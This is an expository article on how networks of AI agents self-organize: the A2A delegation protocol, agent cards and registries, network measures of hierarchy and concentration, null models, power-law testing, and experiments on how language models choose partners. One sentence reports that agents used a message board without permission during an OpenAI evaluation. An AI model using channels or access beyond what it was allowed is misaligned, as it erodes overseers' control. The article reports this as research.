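# Emergent organizational structure in self-assembling networks of AI agents

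## How AI agents find one another and hand over work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and exchanging messages with people and other programs. In most multi-agent systems, an engineer decides in advance what each agent does and which agents it gives work to. Agents can now also find other agents while they run, give them tasks and receive tasks from them. A self-assembling network is a set of agents whose links form this way. It can develop an organizational structure that nobody designed, in which a few agents give out most of the work, for example, or nearly all information passes through a single agent. Research on how this happens is new and draws on network science, the theory of human organizations and simulations.

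Delegation, in the broad sense, means that one agent gives another a task, with or without the permissions and budget to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation more narrowly, as also transferring authority and responsibility and therefore including accountability for the outcome. The broad sense is better suited to describing networks, because agents can pass on tasks without any of these. The delegation graph has an arrow for each delegation, from the agent that assigns the task to the agent that receives it. When agent A gives B a task and B passes part of it to C, the graph contains the chain A → B → C.

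An emergent structure is a lasting pattern of links or roles that no designer specified. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when designers assign the roles, researchers ask how well agents perform within that structure, but in an open-ended environment they ask what structure the agents' local interactions produce.

### One delegation, step by step

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is the most prominent public standard for passing work between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Since August 2026 it has been hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation and also hosts the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting an agent to tools. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a planner agent that asks a vendor's agent it has never dealt with for a driving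 route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport that avoids tolls.

The planner first has to decide whether to delegate. It may need to because it lacks the map data or the permission to query it, or it may find that the work costs less elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues list four options for such an agent: do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, give it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a stranger. They take the idea from transaction cost economics, which explains why firms exist by the cost of negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence, and a network of strangers grows only where agents choose the fourth option often enough.

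Next the planner needs to find candidates. In A2A, every agent open to work publishes an agent card, a short structured file that describes it. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to get one. The planner can fetch the card from a fixed address on the vendor's web domain, if it knows the domain. It can query a registry, a directory of agents searchable by capability, with a request such as "image generation, with streaming". Or a developer can write the card's location into the planner's settings. A2A standardizes the card but not the registry's interface. In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) still listed consolidating registry work among the project's plans.

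Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026, *We Have All the Cards*). Some specify where to send requests, which formats to use and how to log in. The name, the description and the list of skills contain ordinary prose, and each skill can include sample requests. This prose goes straight into the context window of the planner's language model, which then decides whether to call the vendor, with no human review in between. An optional cryptographic signature can establish who published the card, but not whether the vendor's agent is good at routes. Ghumare advises developers to think of the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation", since a routing agent reads the skills when it decides where to send work.

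After choosing a vendor's agent, the planner sends it the request. If the request needs more than a quick reply, the vendor's agent opens a task with an identifier and a state. The state is first "submitted" and then "working". The task can pause if the vendor's agent needs more input or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected.

A2A relies on existing identity standards for access rights, and separate payment protocols handle budgets. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes an authorization framework in which a human gives an agent certain powers, some of which the agent may pass on to another agent. Limits on this delegation include conditions (such as use only for data in the EU), an expiry time, a requirement that several parties approve, and a maximum number of delegation steps, K. The depth limit directly restricts only the part of the delegation graph that carries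 authority, so an agent at the end of the permitted chain could still ask another agent for help with work that needs no special access.

The finished route comes back as what A2A calls an artifact. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) points out that later agents may use or relay such outputs, so one result can feed several further delegations. The vendor's agent may also have delegated work, perhaps to an agent with live traffic data, and the planner might not find out. A2A's designers treat the other agent as opaque so, as Ghumare explains, the caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but cannot see the other agent's tools or plan. Each agent therefore has information only about the arrows that begin or end at itself, and drawing the whole graph requires collecting the logs of all the agents.

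### Four ways in which links arise

In a registry search, the agent with a task makes first contact. It links to the candidate whose card ranks highest or reads best, which is one reason registries can concentrate work on a few agents.

In a task auction, an agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer assigns it to one of the bidders. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this sequence back to the Contract Net Protocol in the early literature on multi-agent systems, decades before language models. Bids can include whether the bidder currently has time, which a card usually doesn't, so an auction can in principle steer work away from a busy agent, depending on the rule for choosing among bids.

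An agent can also create, or spawn, a new agent and give it a task. Unlike the other routes, spawning gives the new agent exactly one link at first, to its parent. If all the links in a network come from spawning, n agents have n − 1 links and form a tree with the first agent at the root. This hierarchy results from how the links form, so it is not evidence of the root agent's abilities. The structure becomes informative when agents form links across the tree or stop taking work from their parents.

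The remaining route is a shared message space, such as a board, a common file or a broadcast channel that many agents can read. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design without a central directory. An agent compresses its task into a fixed-size digest and broadcasts it across a peer-to-peer network. Each agent that receives the digest uses its own language model to judge whether the task is relevant, and interested agents ask to connect with the initiator. The parties then check identities and reputations and negotiate how to divide the work and the gains. So far, the evidence for this design comes from simulations and a prototype of one component. Agents can also improvise a shared space. The evaluator METR reported that agents used a message board without permission during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Many links in a shared space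 carry information but no task, so a map of who reads whom can look quite different from the delegation graph.

Real systems combine these routes. An agent may find a coordinator through a registry, and the coordinator may then spawn ten helpers that communicate through a shared board. The protocols also cover different parts of the process. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), A2A covers which agent should handle a task, the Agent Network Protocol covers how messages reach the right agent without a central registry, and ERC-8004, a set of registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, covers which agents deserve trust.

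### Designed workflows and unplanned structure

In a designed workflow, the designer decides which agents delegate to which before the first message is sent. Tomašev and colleagues describe most delegation in current multi-agent systems this way, as hard-coded and highly constrained. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, describe open networks in which agents with different owners enter and leave freely, advertise abilities that nobody can readily verify, and pass tasks on over several steps. These networks have no common identity provider or audit system.

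Either kind of system can use an open protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its mobile operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. Celia hands long-running tasks to the app agents. It is a hub, an agent with far more links than the others, because Huawei designed it to be one.

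Structure is "unplanned" here if the rules leave it open, even though people wrote the message format, ranked the registry's results, picked the language model and set the budgets, and all of these choices influence the outcome. If an engineer could name the future coordinator from the configuration files alone, the structure is designed. If the same rules produce different coordinators in different runs, or produce a coordinator when no rule mentions one, then at least that part of the structure is emergent.

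In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested eight coordination protocols on 25,000 tasks, with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful protocol, the designer fixed the order in which agents took turns, while the agents chose their own roles. It scored 14% better than central coordination and 44% better than full autonomy, although weaker models did better under rigid structure. Eight agents invented 5,006 distinct roles, some agents chose to sit tasks out, and agents formed hierarchies without being told to.

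The roles clearly came from the agents. There were so many for eight agents, though, that most are unlikely to have lasted, and a role that appears for one task and then vanishes is more variety than structure. Some of the ranking in the hierarchies may have come from the designer, because a fixed order of turns already treats early and late agents differently. Shuffling the order and running the same tasks again would show whether a hierarchy follows the order, and so comes from the design, or follows particular agents whatever their turn.

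### Prominence and authority

An agent can be prominent in a network without having authority over it. Prominence depends on how many links an agent has or how much of the network's traffic passes through it. Authority is the recognized right to assign, approve or stop other agents' work and have those decisions followed. An agent that summarizes a busy message board for everyone else is prominent, though it may never have given an order. Another agent may have only two links but have authority over spending because it must approve every payment from the account.

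An agent's position in the network is easy to confuse with its authority, because logs record messages, which show only position. A2A's task states help a little. If an agent sends out fifty tasks and forty end in the "rejected" state, it has much less authority than the number of tasks it sent would suggest. The accepted tasks are still ambiguous, since an agent may take on work because the sender is in charge, because the sender pays, or because its model tends to comply with any request.

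Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organization theory, the zone of indifference, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over once it has accepted someone's authority. In people the zone depends on the relationship, but they argue that in current AI systems safety training and system instructions set its limits, and the model goes along with requests that fall within them. If they are right, authority among agents may be very easy to acquire, and a prominent agent could become a coordinator just by starting to send instructions. They also warn that a wide zone lets small misunderstandings pass unchallenged down a chain of agents.

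### How common open delegation is in late 2026

Many companies support the standards, but public measurements so far show little delegation between agents that found each other in the open. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organizations supporting A2A in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and reported production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into their cloud platforms. These claims come from the standard's own promoters, who do not report how many tasks agents delegated or how many of those went to an agent the sender had found by itself.

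Few public web domains publish A2A agent cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This probably understates the use of A2A as a whole, because the search misses private registries and company networks, and the check for version 1.0's required fields would have excluded cards in an older format. Even a hundred times as many public cards would be few compared with the number of domains.

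Blockchain registries list far more agents, but most entries have no valid description of a service. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that declared at least one service, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. More than half of the Ethereum entries had no working description because their owners had never filled in an address for one.

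*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total had reached 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains by 3 August. Its counts for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May figures, so the two teams evidently counted differently, and the apparent growth is somewhat uncertain.

Jin and colleagues also measured payments, which are harder to dismiss as placeholders. Over 30 days, they found 11.64 million settlements on Base through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. In total, 16,892 buyers paid 84,314 sellers about $639,000, an average of 5.5 cents per payment. The average buyer paid 689 times in the month. That frequency fits repeated calls to a paid data service better than hiring strangers for open-ended work, and a simple script that buys the same price feed every hour would produce the same payment record as an agent that delegates.

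## How hierarchy, bottlenecks and concentration are measured

Once someone has collected the logs and drawn the delegation graph, measures from network science can show how hierarchical it is, where its bottlenecks lie and how unevenly the agents assign work. These measures often point to different agents, even in a small network. Suppose that agents A to H have made eight assignments:

- A gave tasks to B and C.
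- B gave tasks to D, E and F.
- C gave a task to F.
- F gave tasks to G and H.

### Assignments, reach and depth

An agent's out-degree is the number of arrows that leave it, and its in-degree is the number that arrive. If aᵢⱼ is 1 when agent i has assigned work to agent j, and 0 otherwise, then:

out-degree of i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

in-degree of i = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ

In a delegation graph, out-degree equals span of control, the number of agents that one agent directly assigns tasks to or supervises. B has the widest span, 3, and made 3 of the 8 assignments. If B gave F ten more tasks, its span would still be 3, but it would have made 13 of 18 assignments. An analyst therefore has to state whether a figure counts agents or tasks.

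An agent's reach is the number of other agents it can reach by following the arrows. A's reach is 7, B's is 5, C's is 3 and F's is 2, while the other four agents reach nobody. The total, 17, is the number of ordered pairs in which the first agent can reach the second. A mistake in A's instructions can reach G even if A has no information about G. Depth is the number of steps from the top agent to the most distant one, here 3, as in A → B → F → G.

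### Bottlenecks

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between others:

betweenness of i = Σ σⱼₖ(i) / σⱼₖ

Here σⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths from j to k, and σⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. The sum covers every ordered pair of other agents connected by a path.

F lies on every route from A, B and C to G and H, which makes six pairs, so its betweenness is 6. B is on the only route from A to D and the only route from A to E, which adds 2. It is also on one of the two equally short routes from A to each of F, G and H, which adds a half for each and brings its total to 3.5. C has only those three halves, so it scores 1.5. A scores 0 because work starts there and never passes through it.

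*Axioms for Centrality* (2013) notes that removing nodes in order of betweenness breaks up a network very quickly. Removing F reduces the 17 ordered pairs to 6. Of the 11 lost pairs, five had F at one end and six were connected only through F.

| Agent | In-degree | Out-degree | Reach | Betweenness | Pairs left without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 9 |
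| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 13 |
| D, E (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| G, H (each) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Three agents could therefore be considered "in charge". A is at the top and has the widest reach, and B hands out the most work. Removing F would disrupt the network most, although F takes work from two other agents and reaches only two. An engineer would start with A when tracing a bad instruction to its origin, but would be more concerned about F when planning for outages.

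Standard algorithms for betweenness treat a link's weight as its length, so *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) advises inverting weights that measure the strength of a tie. Otherwise, the ten extra tasks from B to F would count as extra distance between them.

### Concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top few agents' share of the total. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) analyzed a month of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagements.

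The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, takes every agent into account and also works for assignments:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of assignments that agent i made, n is the number of agents and x̄ is the average number of assignments per agent. G is 0 when all agents make the same number of assignments. It reaches its maximum of (n − 1)/n, or 0.875 for eight agents, when one agent makes every assignment. In the example G is 0.59, mostly because four agents assigned nothing. Among the other four, it is only 0.19.

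The top agents' share of the work can be calculated among active agents or among all agents. Either figure is defensible, but researchers have to state which they used. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) calculated both for groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents.

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, avoids this choice. It is the sum of squared shares, H = Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of all assignments. In the example, H = (3/8)² + (2/8)² + (2/8)² + (1/8)² = 0.28. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of assigners. Here it is 3.6, which means assignments are as concentrated as if 3.6 agents had each made the same number. If eight idle agents joined, the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.59 to 0.80, but the effective number would not change. The Herfindahl index is therefore better for open registries,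 where most entries may be placeholders.

One agent's share does not determine the effective number. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods in July 2026. If that was the largest share, the effective number could have been anywhere from 10 to nearly 100.

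Estimates from small networks are imprecise. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.58 for an economy with 22 seats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.72. That range covers both moderate inequality and heavy concentration. A second coefficient, based on a more direct measure of the agents' activity, was 0.75, so the choice of what to count also affected the result.

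### How close a network is to a pure hierarchy

In 1994 the organization researcher David Krackhardt proposed measuring hierarchy by how far a network departs from an out-tree. In an out-tree, one agent is at the top and every other agent has exactly one direct superior. Krackhardt broke this down into four conditions and scored each from 0 (as many violations as possible) to 1 (none):

- **Connectedness.** Every pair of agents has a path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The example scores 1.
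- **Hierarchy.** If one agent can reach another, the other cannot reach it back. The score is the share of pairs with a directed path in which the path runs only one way. The example again scores 1.
- **Efficiency.** The network has no more links than it needs to hold together, which is n − 1 for n agents. With m links in a connected network, the score is 1 − [m − (n − 1)] / [(n − 1)(n − 2)/2]. The example has one link too many out of a possible 21, so it scores 20/21, or 0.95.
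- **Least upper bound.** Every pair of agents has a closest common superior, who could settle a dispute between them. G and H have F, while B and C have A. The example scores 1.

F has two superiors, which is the only departure from a pure hierarchy. This lowers the score on one scale by 0.05, which may badly understate the problem if B and C give F conflicting instructions.

The hierarchy score, by contrast, can change sharply when a single link is added or removed. If H asked A to do one small task, A, B, C, F and H could all reach one another, and the score would drop from 1 to 0.6. *Random walk hierarchy measure* (2015) gives the extreme case, in which a ring of agents scores 0 and deleting any one link turns it into a chain that scores 1.

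In *A second look at Krackhardt's graph theoretical dimensions of informal organizations*, Everett and Krackhardt (2011) concede that the formal least upper bound does not match the idea of a closest common boss. In one of their examples, the least upper bound is 20 steps away from both agents, even though another agent is directly above them. They suggest requiring only that a pair of agents have some common superior.

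They also argue that ignoring the arrows' direction makes sense only if information flows back up. If it flows only down, they would replace connectedness with 1 − (V − 1)/(n − 1), where V is the smallest number of agents that can together reach everyone. In the example, A alone can reach everyone, so V = 1 and the score is still 1.

A different approach is to ask how far the top agent's reach exceeds everyone else's. *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (2012) defines global reaching centrality as:

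GRC = Σᵢ (Cmax − Cᵢ) / (n − 1)

Cᵢ is the share of the other agents that i can reach, and Cmax is the highest such share. The example scores 0.80. A star, in which one agent assigns work to all the others and no other agent assigns any, scores 1. A chain of eight agents scores only 0.57, although it fully meets all four of Krackhardt's conditions. The textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) considers this measure too strict for that reason, and measures based only on cycles too lenient. A claim that a network "became more hierarchical" is hard to assess without knowing which measure its author used.

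### What chance alone would produce

Randomly placed links can make some agents hand out more work than others. A measured pattern should therefore be compared with a null model, a set of random networks that share some basic features with the real one. The simplest null model has the same number of agents and links. If eight links are placed at random among eight agents, with no duplicates and no agent assigning to itself, some agent makes three or more assignments in about 40% of cases. B's lead is therefore weak evidence of any organizing process. An agent that reaches all seven others appears in only about 4% of cases, so A's position looks much less like chance.

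A stricter null model, the configuration model, also preserves every agent's in-degree and out-degree and shuffles only who links to whom. In the example, 192 graphs meet these constraints. A reaches every other agent in 162 of them (84%), and F's betweenness is 6 or more in 134 (70%). F's role as a bottleneck is unsurprising given that it takes work from two agents and passes work to two. This leaves unexplained how the agents came to have those numbers of links.

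The null model should also reflect how the links arise. In a network built entirely by spawning, the first agent can reach every other agent in every run, so the 4% figure would be the wrong comparison.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, applied the stricter test to 17,417 agents and 161,320 links. They repeatedly rewired the network while preserving all degrees, then measured each difference as z = (observed value − mean of the rewired networks) / their standard deviation. Moltbook had more clustering than its rewired versions, meaning that agents linked to the same agent were more often linked to each other. But the share of agents in the largest connected group was about what the degrees alone would produce. Without this comparison, both results might have looked like signs of social organization.

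Such comparisons concern only the pattern of links; whether the agents' actions are coordinated is a separate question, for which information-theoretic tests exist.

### Why small networks cannot establish a power law

Studies of agent networks often claim that the number of links per agent follows a power law: for k above some minimum, the share of agents with k links is proportional to k^(−α), where α is a constant, often between 2 and 3. Most agents then have few links, and a handful have very many. Such networks are called scale-free.

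Many distributions look like a power law on a chart. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes what has become the standard test. The analyst fits the best power law, generates artificial data from it, and checks whether the real data deviate from the fit more than the artificial data do. If the power law passes, the analyst compares it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which can also produce a few very large values. In the paper's own trials, samples of 100 or fewer observations drawn from log-normal and exponential distributions typically passed as power laws.

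Eight agents are too few to test whether a network is scale-free, meaning that the number of connections per agent follows a power law. They supply only eight observations, and none of them can assign work to more than seven others. A team of 50 is still too small by the standard of *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2018), which required at least 50 nodes in the upper tail of the distribution alone for anything beyond its weakest grades of evidence. Only 4% of the 927 network data sets it examined, from many fields, met its strictest standard.

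Other researchers dispute how rare scale-free networks are. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) finds them common under a looser definition, and *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that limited size can hide a genuine power law. If so, data from a small network cannot rule out a power law either.

The evidence for power laws in large populations of AI agents is mixed. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) finds extreme inequality in the links that Moltbook's agents receive, but a pure power law fits only part of the range. According to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), the number of comments per post fitted a power law during Moltbook's launch, but a log-normal fitted better over the whole period studied.

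Venkatesh and Cui report power laws with a cutoff, even though their groups had at most 512 agents. They measured chains of reasoning steps, and even a small group produces thousands of these. Their estimates of α were unstable below about 64 agents. The result describes how large those chains grow and doesn't establish how links are distributed among agents.

Even a well-established power law would not reveal its cause, since Broido and Clauset point out that several different mechanisms produce one. Finding a bottleneck doesn't require a power law either, because F is equally indispensable whatever the distribution.

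### What message counts miss

Assignments can be hard to extract from logs, so many studies count messages instead. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), for example, measures an agent's importance by how intensively it communicates. This captures prominence but not authority, because D could have the highest count just by sending everyone hourly progress reports.

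The meaning of an arrow also changes between studies. Hou and Ji draw one from each commenter to the agent it replies to, so an agent with a high out-degree on Moltbook replies to many others. In a delegation graph, a high out-degree means that the agent gives work to many others. Everett and Krackhardt acknowledge that Krackhardt's original paper never defined the relation it measured, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

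Hou and Ji found that a small group of agents on Moltbook started an exceptionally large number of interactions. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that no agent there stayed influential for long and that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with. A snapshot of message counts could therefore make some agents look like leaders when hardly any others followed them.

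A graph of accepted assignments comes closer to measuring authority. If D and E rejected their tasks, B would drop from three assignments to one, and A and F would have the most, with two each. This graph still wouldn't show an agent's power to stop the others' work if the agent had never used it. That power would appear only in the system's permissions.

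## How agents that are already prominent attract more connections

Agents that start out equal can end up with very unequal numbers of links. The best-known explanation is preferential attachment, the tendency of new links to go to agents that already have many. The idea long predates AI agents. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, modeled it among scientific papers, where the more citations a paper has, the more likely it is to gain another. The model does not penalize papers for going uncited. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), applied the same principle to growing networks in general, including networks of web pages and film actors.

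### From a simple rule to unequal networks

In Barabási and Albert's model, a network starts with a few agents, and one newcomer arrives at each step. The newcomer makes m links to agents that are already there. The chance that a link goes to agent i is proportional to kᵢ, the number of links i already has:

chance of i = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

An agent with 20 links is therefore ten times as likely to get the next one as an agent with 2.

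Barabási, Albert and Jeong, in *Mean-field theory for scale-free random networks*, work out the consequences by treating this chance as a steady rate of growth. After t steps the network has about mt links. Each link has two ends, so the agents' link counts add up to 2mt. The next newcomer makes m links, of which agent i can expect m × kᵢ / 2mt = kᵢ / 2t. An agent that arrived at step tᵢ with m links then has, on average:

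kᵢ(t) = m √(t / tᵢ)

Suppose each new agent forms m links and prefers agents that already have many. After 10,000 steps, an agent that arrived at step 10 has about 32m links, and one that arrived at step 1,000 has about 3.2m. If newcomers chose at random, the earlier agent would still have more links, but the totals would be about 7.9m and 3.3m. Preferential attachment therefore gives the earlier agent about four times as many links as random choice would, with little change to the later agent's total.

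The distribution of links follows from the same formula. An agent has more than k links only if it arrived before step m²t/k², so the share of such agents is m²/k². For example, one agent in a hundred has more than ten times the m links it started with. The share with exactly k links is about 2m²/k³, a power law with an exponent of 3. In this model, the earliest 1% of agents hold 10% of all link ends, compared with 3.3% if newcomers choose at random. Activity on Moltbook was a good deal more concentrated than in the model, with the top 1% of agents accounting for 29% of engagements.

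Barabási and Albert also tested growth and preferential attachment separately. When the network grew but new agents chose their connections at random, highly connected agents practically disappeared. With preferential attachment but no new agents, a power law appeared early on and then broke down, because every agent eventually linked to every other. A fixed team of eight agents is more like the second case, so we shouldn't expect the square-root formula to hold for it.

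The size of the hubs also depends on how strongly new links favor well-connected nodes. Suppose a node's chance of gaining a link is proportional to kᵅ instead of k, where k is the number of links it already has. In Barabási and Albert's simulations, only α = 1 produced a power-law distribution of links. If α is above 1, a few hubs end up with nearly all the links, and if it is below 1, hubs stay much smaller.

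When links represent delegated tasks, their direction also matters. If newcomers bring tasks and give them to well-connected agents, those agents gain incoming links and become popular workers, but they become coordinators only if they pass the work on. A newcomer starts with no incoming links, and it would never gain any if its chance of receiving one were strictly proportional to the number it already had. Models of directed networks therefore give every agent a small baseline chance of receiving a link.

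### When a better latecomer wins

Pure preferential attachment takes no account of ability. Two agents that arrive together should end up with about the same number of links, and the oldest agents should lead. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* (2001), point out that some websites overtake much older ones within a short time. They give each agent a fitness, ηᵢ, which stays constant and multiplies its chance of attracting a link:

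chance of i = ηᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼkⱼ

Links now grow at a rate that depends on fitness:

kᵢ(t) = m (t / tᵢ)^(ηᵢ/C)

The constant C depends on how fitness is spread across the population. If all agents have a fitness of 1, C is 2 and an agent's connections again grow with the square root of time. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255.

An agent with a fitness of 0.3 that arrived at step 10 and one with a fitness of 0.9 that arrived at step 1,000 would each have about 5.2*m* links at step 10,000. By step 100,000, the later agent would have three times as many links as the earlier one. A fitter agent can therefore overtake an earlier one, but if it joins when the network is 100 times as old as when the earlier agent joined, it needs a long time to catch up, and many self-assembling networks may not run for long enough.

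Fitness can also concentrate links more heavily. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási distinguish networks in which first movers have an advantage, the fit get rich, or the winner takes all. Which kind emerges depends on how fitness is distributed. In a winner-takes-all network, one agent keeps a substantial share of all links however large the network becomes. According to *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018), researchers have found papers in citation networks that behave like such winners.

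Fitness here means only the ability to attract links. Bianconi and Barabási attribute a website's success to "a combination of good content and marketing", and an agent might likewise owe its fitness more to a well-written card than to good work. An agent's fitness is also likely to change, since its owner can replace the underlying language model overnight. Arrival times help to show whether age or fitness explains the hubs. If nearly all the hubs arrived early, age may be enough to explain them, but if late arrivals keep overtaking older agents, something about the newer agents must be attracting links.

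### Whom language models choose to link to

Both models assume a rule of choice, and researchers have tested whether language models follow a similar one. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, grew networks of 200 agents. Each newcomer read a list of who was linked to whom and picked one member to connect with. All the language models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose well-connected members more often than chance would predict, though GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference. When the list gave only each member's number of links, the agents concentrated their links on the best-connected members, and the networks became roughly star-shaped.

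Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million choices from four models. Each newcomer saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members and chose between two and five of them. When the prompt gave only link counts, the resulting networks looked more like networks grown by always picking the most connected members in the sample than like Barabási and Albert's. This is a much stronger preference for connected members than proportional attachment. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert note that the models may have relied on link counts because they had no other information.

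The size of the sample limits how big a hub can get under such a rule, because a newcomer can't link to an agent it hasn't seen. In a network of 1,500 agents, the most connected agent would end up with about 220 links if each newcomer saw 50 random members, and about 60 if each saw 10. A short list doesn't limit hubs in this way if a registry puts the most popular agents at the top.

Papachristou and Yuan also tested choices with richer information, using real networks of college friends on Facebook, phone callers in Andorra and employees of a company. They removed one contact from each person and asked a language model to choose between that contact and several people the person wasn't linked to. They then fitted a formula to the choices:

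chance of j ∝ (links j has)ᵃ × (traits shared with j)ʰ × (contacts shared with j)ᶜ

The exponents show how much each factor counts. These are the lowest and highest values among five language models:

| Network | Existing links (a) | Shared traits (h) | Shared contacts (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College friends | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.47 to 2.57 | −0.06 to 0.84 |
| Phone callers | 0.21 to 0.54 | 0.21 to 3.92 | −0.24 to −0.04 |
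| Company employees | 0.42 to 1.38 | −2.44 to −0.36 | −0.02 to 1.13 |

The exponent a plays the same role as α, so proportional attachment would give 1. The comparison is rough because Papachristou and Yuan rescaled the variables before fitting. Even so, popularity seems to have mattered much less among friends and callers than it did when the models were given only link counts. In most of these cases homophily, the tendency to link to similar others, was stronger. For GPT-4 at one of the colleges, doubling the number of shared traits made a person almost four times as attractive, while doubling the number of links made them only a third more attractive.

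In the company, where the only trait was whether someone was a manager or a subordinate, the preference was reversed, and the models favored people of the other rank. Papachristou and Yuan interpret this as employees seeking out managers to advance their careers. If agents choose whom to delegate work to in a similar way, the word "manager" on an agent's card could attract links before the agent has managed anything.

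Homophily doesn't require a meaningful trait. In another of Papachristou and Yuan's experiments, agents with randomly assigned traits sorted themselves by favorite color about as strongly as by hobby, although a shared lucky number mattered less. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert added one trait at a time to the link counts, the models no longer simply chose the most connected members. They linked more within their own group, most of all when the trait was political orientation. Such sorting can divide a network into clusters with separate hubs.

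One-sided preferences can give the preferred group more connections. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, agents described as having no college degree linked to those with a degree more often than the reverse, and the groups that attracted such links had more links on average. The equivalent in a self-assembling network would be agents built on cheap models all seeking out agents built on an expensive one.

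These experiments show that language models can be drawn to popularity, but they are weaker evidence about delegation. The prompts mostly described making friends or joining a social network, the models are now old, and no agent had work to hand over. An agent that needs a route to the airport has better reasons for choosing a partner than how many friends that partner has.

### Agents that pitch for each other's attention

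Zhang and Krishnamurthy, in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (July 2026), studied a setup closer to a working network. Their agents answered questions together or debated them. Each agent received only one of five snippets of evidence, so it needed the others' help to answer well. The agents belonged to two types, R and B, which differed in their language model, their role or both.

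Each run started with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and lasted 100 steps. At each step the software drew one of three events:

- a new agent joined and approached existing agents (25% of steps);
- a new agent joined and existing agents approached it (25%);
- existing agents approached one another (50%).

The paper describes networks of 100 agents, but at its default settings a newcomer arrives in only half of the 100 steps, so the network ends up with about 54 agents.

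Each event involved three approaches. The approaching agent wrote a paragraph to persuade the other agent to work with it. The other agent accepted or refused. If it accepted, it decided how much text, how many extra rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to grant. These amounts became the weights of the link, which the software rescaled so that every step added the same total weight to the network.

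Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence by dividing its outgoing weight by its incoming weight. A type scores high if its members receive a lot of attention from others and give little in return. This ratio measures prominence, since no agent in the experiment assigned work to another.

Stronger models usually became more central. GPT-4.1 had more influence than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Proprietary models also generally outranked open ones from other families. Grok, for example, outranked Mistral.

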